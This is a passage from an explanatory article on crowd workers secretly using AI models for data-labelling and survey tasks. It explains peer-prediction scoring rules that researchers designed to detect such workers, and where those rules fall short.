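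The share of workers who admit to using AI depends on the question. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Guntuku and colleagues, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. In another survey of Prolific workers, described by Stanford's business school, about a third said they had used it for open-ended questions.

None of these figures measures labelling alone. About half the assisted submissions that Guntuku and colleagues identified involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't check. Requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases where the instructions clearly banned AI. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI, but dismissals don't show how often workers use it.

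*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), should provide more evidence. They planned to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific for tasks that include data labelling, and to vary the base pay, the bonus and the penalty for using AI. The trial runs until the end of December 2026.

Simple checks catch some of these workers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the rest, perhaps because they pasted the questions that needed written answers into a chatbot and clicked through the others. But the people flagged in the keystroke study outperformed everyone else, so a requester can't rely on careless work to identify them. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk also worked poorly, since 29% of people then gave useless answers,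 such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

### Paying only for what the model doesn't supply

A long answer may show a chatbot's style, but the label "positive" looks the same whether a person or an AI model chose it, so a requester has to look at many labels together to detect AI use. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in patterns across all of a person's survey answers as well as in individual answers.

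*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Correlated Agreement to do this for labels. The requester first has a model label the items, then sorts them into piles by the model's label. A worker earns a point if their answer to an item matches another worker's, and loses a point if it matches that other worker's answer to a different item *in the same pile*. The requester averages the points within each pile and weights the piles by size.

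With more than two possible answers, the rule decides separately for each pile which answers count as agreeing. For answers *h* and *l* in the pile that the model labelled *k*, it calculates

Δ*ₕₗₖ* = P(*h*, *l* | *k*) − P(*h* | *k*)P(*l* | *k*),

where P(*h*, *l* | *k*) is the probability that two workers answer *h* and *l* on the same item in that pile. The answers agree if Δ*ₕₗₖ* is positive. Two honest workers therefore score, on average,

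Σ*ₖ* P(*k*) Σ*ₕₗ* max(Δ*ₕₗₖ*, 0).

(Zhang and colleagues add up the absolute values of Δ instead, which doubles every honest score and doesn't change which is higher.)

In the review job, suppose the model is right on 90% of reviews and its mistakes are unrelated to the readers' mistakes. Of every 100 reviews it labels positive, 90 are favourable. A reader who is right 70% of the time labels 63 of those 90 positive, and 3 of the other 10, which makes 66. Two readers agree on the same review 58% of the time. On two different reviews from this pile, they agree with probability

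0.66² + 0.34² = 0.551.

The difference is 0.029 points. A worker who submits the same model's labels gives the same answer for every review in the pile, so any partner agrees with that worker equally often on the same review and on different ones, and the score is zero.

| Who is compared | Average score without the piles | Average score with the piles |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.08 each | 0.029 each |
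| A reader and a model user | 0.16 each | 0 |
| Two model users | 0.50 each | 0 |

Without the piles, a worker does better by using the model, whatever the other workers do. With them, reading pays better as long as some of the others read too.

But the reward for reading becomes small and noisy. A point must be worth about $1.04 to cover the effort of reading, up from 37.5 cents. Over 1,000 reviews, a reader would earn 29 points on average and a model user zero, but the model user would still come out ahead by chance roughly one time in six.

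### What the rule assumes, and how it did on real labels

Zhang and colleagues prove two results. The stronger one covers any way a worker might combine their own judgment with a model's answer. It requires that, given the requester's model label, a worker's model label adds almost no information about the truth or about another worker's model label. An honest worker then scores within a small margin of the best possible score.

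The weaker result covers only workers who read some items and copy a model or guess on the rest. It requires that, within the piles, the answers of two honest workers remain more closely related than those of two model users or of a model user and an honest worker. It does not cover someone who reads a comment and then answers "toxic" if either they consider it toxic or the chatbot labels it toxic. Both results also assume that the items look alike beforehand.

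The researchers checked these conditions on two sets of labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers and experts had picked which they preferred from pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled both sets three times.

The stronger condition failed because even separate answers from the same model stayed related after sorting. The weaker condition nearly always held when the requester sampled the model that the workers were using. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 answers remained more closely related (0.26) than two people's answers (0.23). If most of the crowd had used GPT-4 there, the rule would have rewarded them for using it.

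Zhang and colleagues tested detection by replacing up to a fifth of the workers with simulated GPT-4 users and adding others who guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater. A method that ranked workers at random would get 0.50.

| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated Agreement | Dawid–Skene | New rule |
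|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new rule's advantage is slight on the comments and large on the preferences. It also failed badly less often. In the worst tenth of the preference tests, Correlated Agreement scored 0.43 or less, which means it ranked cheats above honest workers more often than not. For the new rule, that cutoff was 0.77. But when the simulated cheats used GPT-3.5 on the same data, Dawid–Skene scored 0.96 and the new rule 0.91. Labelling half the items with the model was usually enough to beat Correlated Agreement.

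All the cheats were simulated, and nobody's pay depended on the scores. The results support using the rule to decide whose work to check more closely. If a requester used the scores to withhold pay, an honest worker with a low score could still lose money.

### If workers use a model the requester didn't sample

The rule depends on the requester guessing which model workers use. Suppose workers use a different model that is also right on 90% of reviews but makes unrelated mistakes. Two workers who share it would average 0.295 points within the requester's piles, ten times as much as two readers. Even one worker using it among honest readers would average 0.058 points, twice as much as the readers earn from one another.

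Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling several models, scoring each worker once with each model's piles, and keeping the lowest score. This worked well in tests where cheating workers chose between two models and the requester had sampled both. It doesn't solve the problem of workers using a model the requester hasn't sampled.

The researchers argue that cheats who each use a different model are less of a worry, because ordinary methods such as Dawid–Skene will treat their answers as outliers. That may be true if people judge better than models, which the researchers assume. In the review job, readers agree with one another on only 58% of reviews, while a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a reader on 66%. A worker who used that model would therefore look like the best in the crowd.

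The similarity of models' mistakes helps the requester by making one model a better stand-in for another. But in the example, two workers who share a model the requester didn't sample still outscore two who read the reviews, unless that model agrees with the requester's on more than about 98.5% of reviews.

### If the model is right

An honest worker will often agree with a good model, and the new rule doesn't directly penalize that. Zhang and colleagues tested a cruder method that gives credit only for agreements that contradict the model, so careful workers get no credit whenever the model is right. Under the new rule, they can still earn points by telling apart the reviews within a pile.

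But as the model improves, the piles contain fewer mistakes for readers to find. If the model in the review job were right 99% of the time, two readers would average only 0.003 points, and a point would have to be worth about $9.50. If the model were perfect, a perfect reader would give the same answers as someone who pasted every review into it.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that pay based on accuracy has a similar limit when the requester supplies the model and pays people to correct its labels. If checking a label takes 3 cents of effort and always reveals a mistake, the requester must pay at least 30 cents per correct final label to make checking worthwhile when the model is wrong 10% of the time, and $3 when it is wrong 1% of the time. More complicated rules can slow this growth, but under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay keeps rising as the model's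 errors disappear.

The proposed solution is to deliberately show workers some wrong labels. If the requester does this on 5% of reviews and pays 60 cents for each one a worker corrects, checking is worth an average of 3 cents a review, however accurate the model is. This is cheap, but it works only while workers can't recognise the planted mistakes. If workers use their own chatbots, the requester can't plant mistakes in the chatbots' answers and would have to find reviews that chatbots get wrong, which may not resemble the other reviews in the job.

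A requester who only wants correct labels may not mind workers sharing a model. If two of the five workers share a model that is right 90% of the time and the other three read the items themselves, the majority label is right 91% of the time, compared with 83.7% when all five read. If three or more use the model, the majority label is right 90% of the time. The labels improve, but the requester overpays for them. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling text, at a thirtieth of the cost. Such a requester would do better to use the model directly.

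Human labels are still worth paying for when the job is to record what people think, as with the preference data, or to check a model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers can't predict when a model's labels will lead them to a false conclusion. It found that even 100 human labels guarded against false positives better than sophisticated corrections to the model's labels. With so few human labels, a handful of workers who paste in a model's answers can undermine the check, because their answers will agree with the model they are supposed to be checking.
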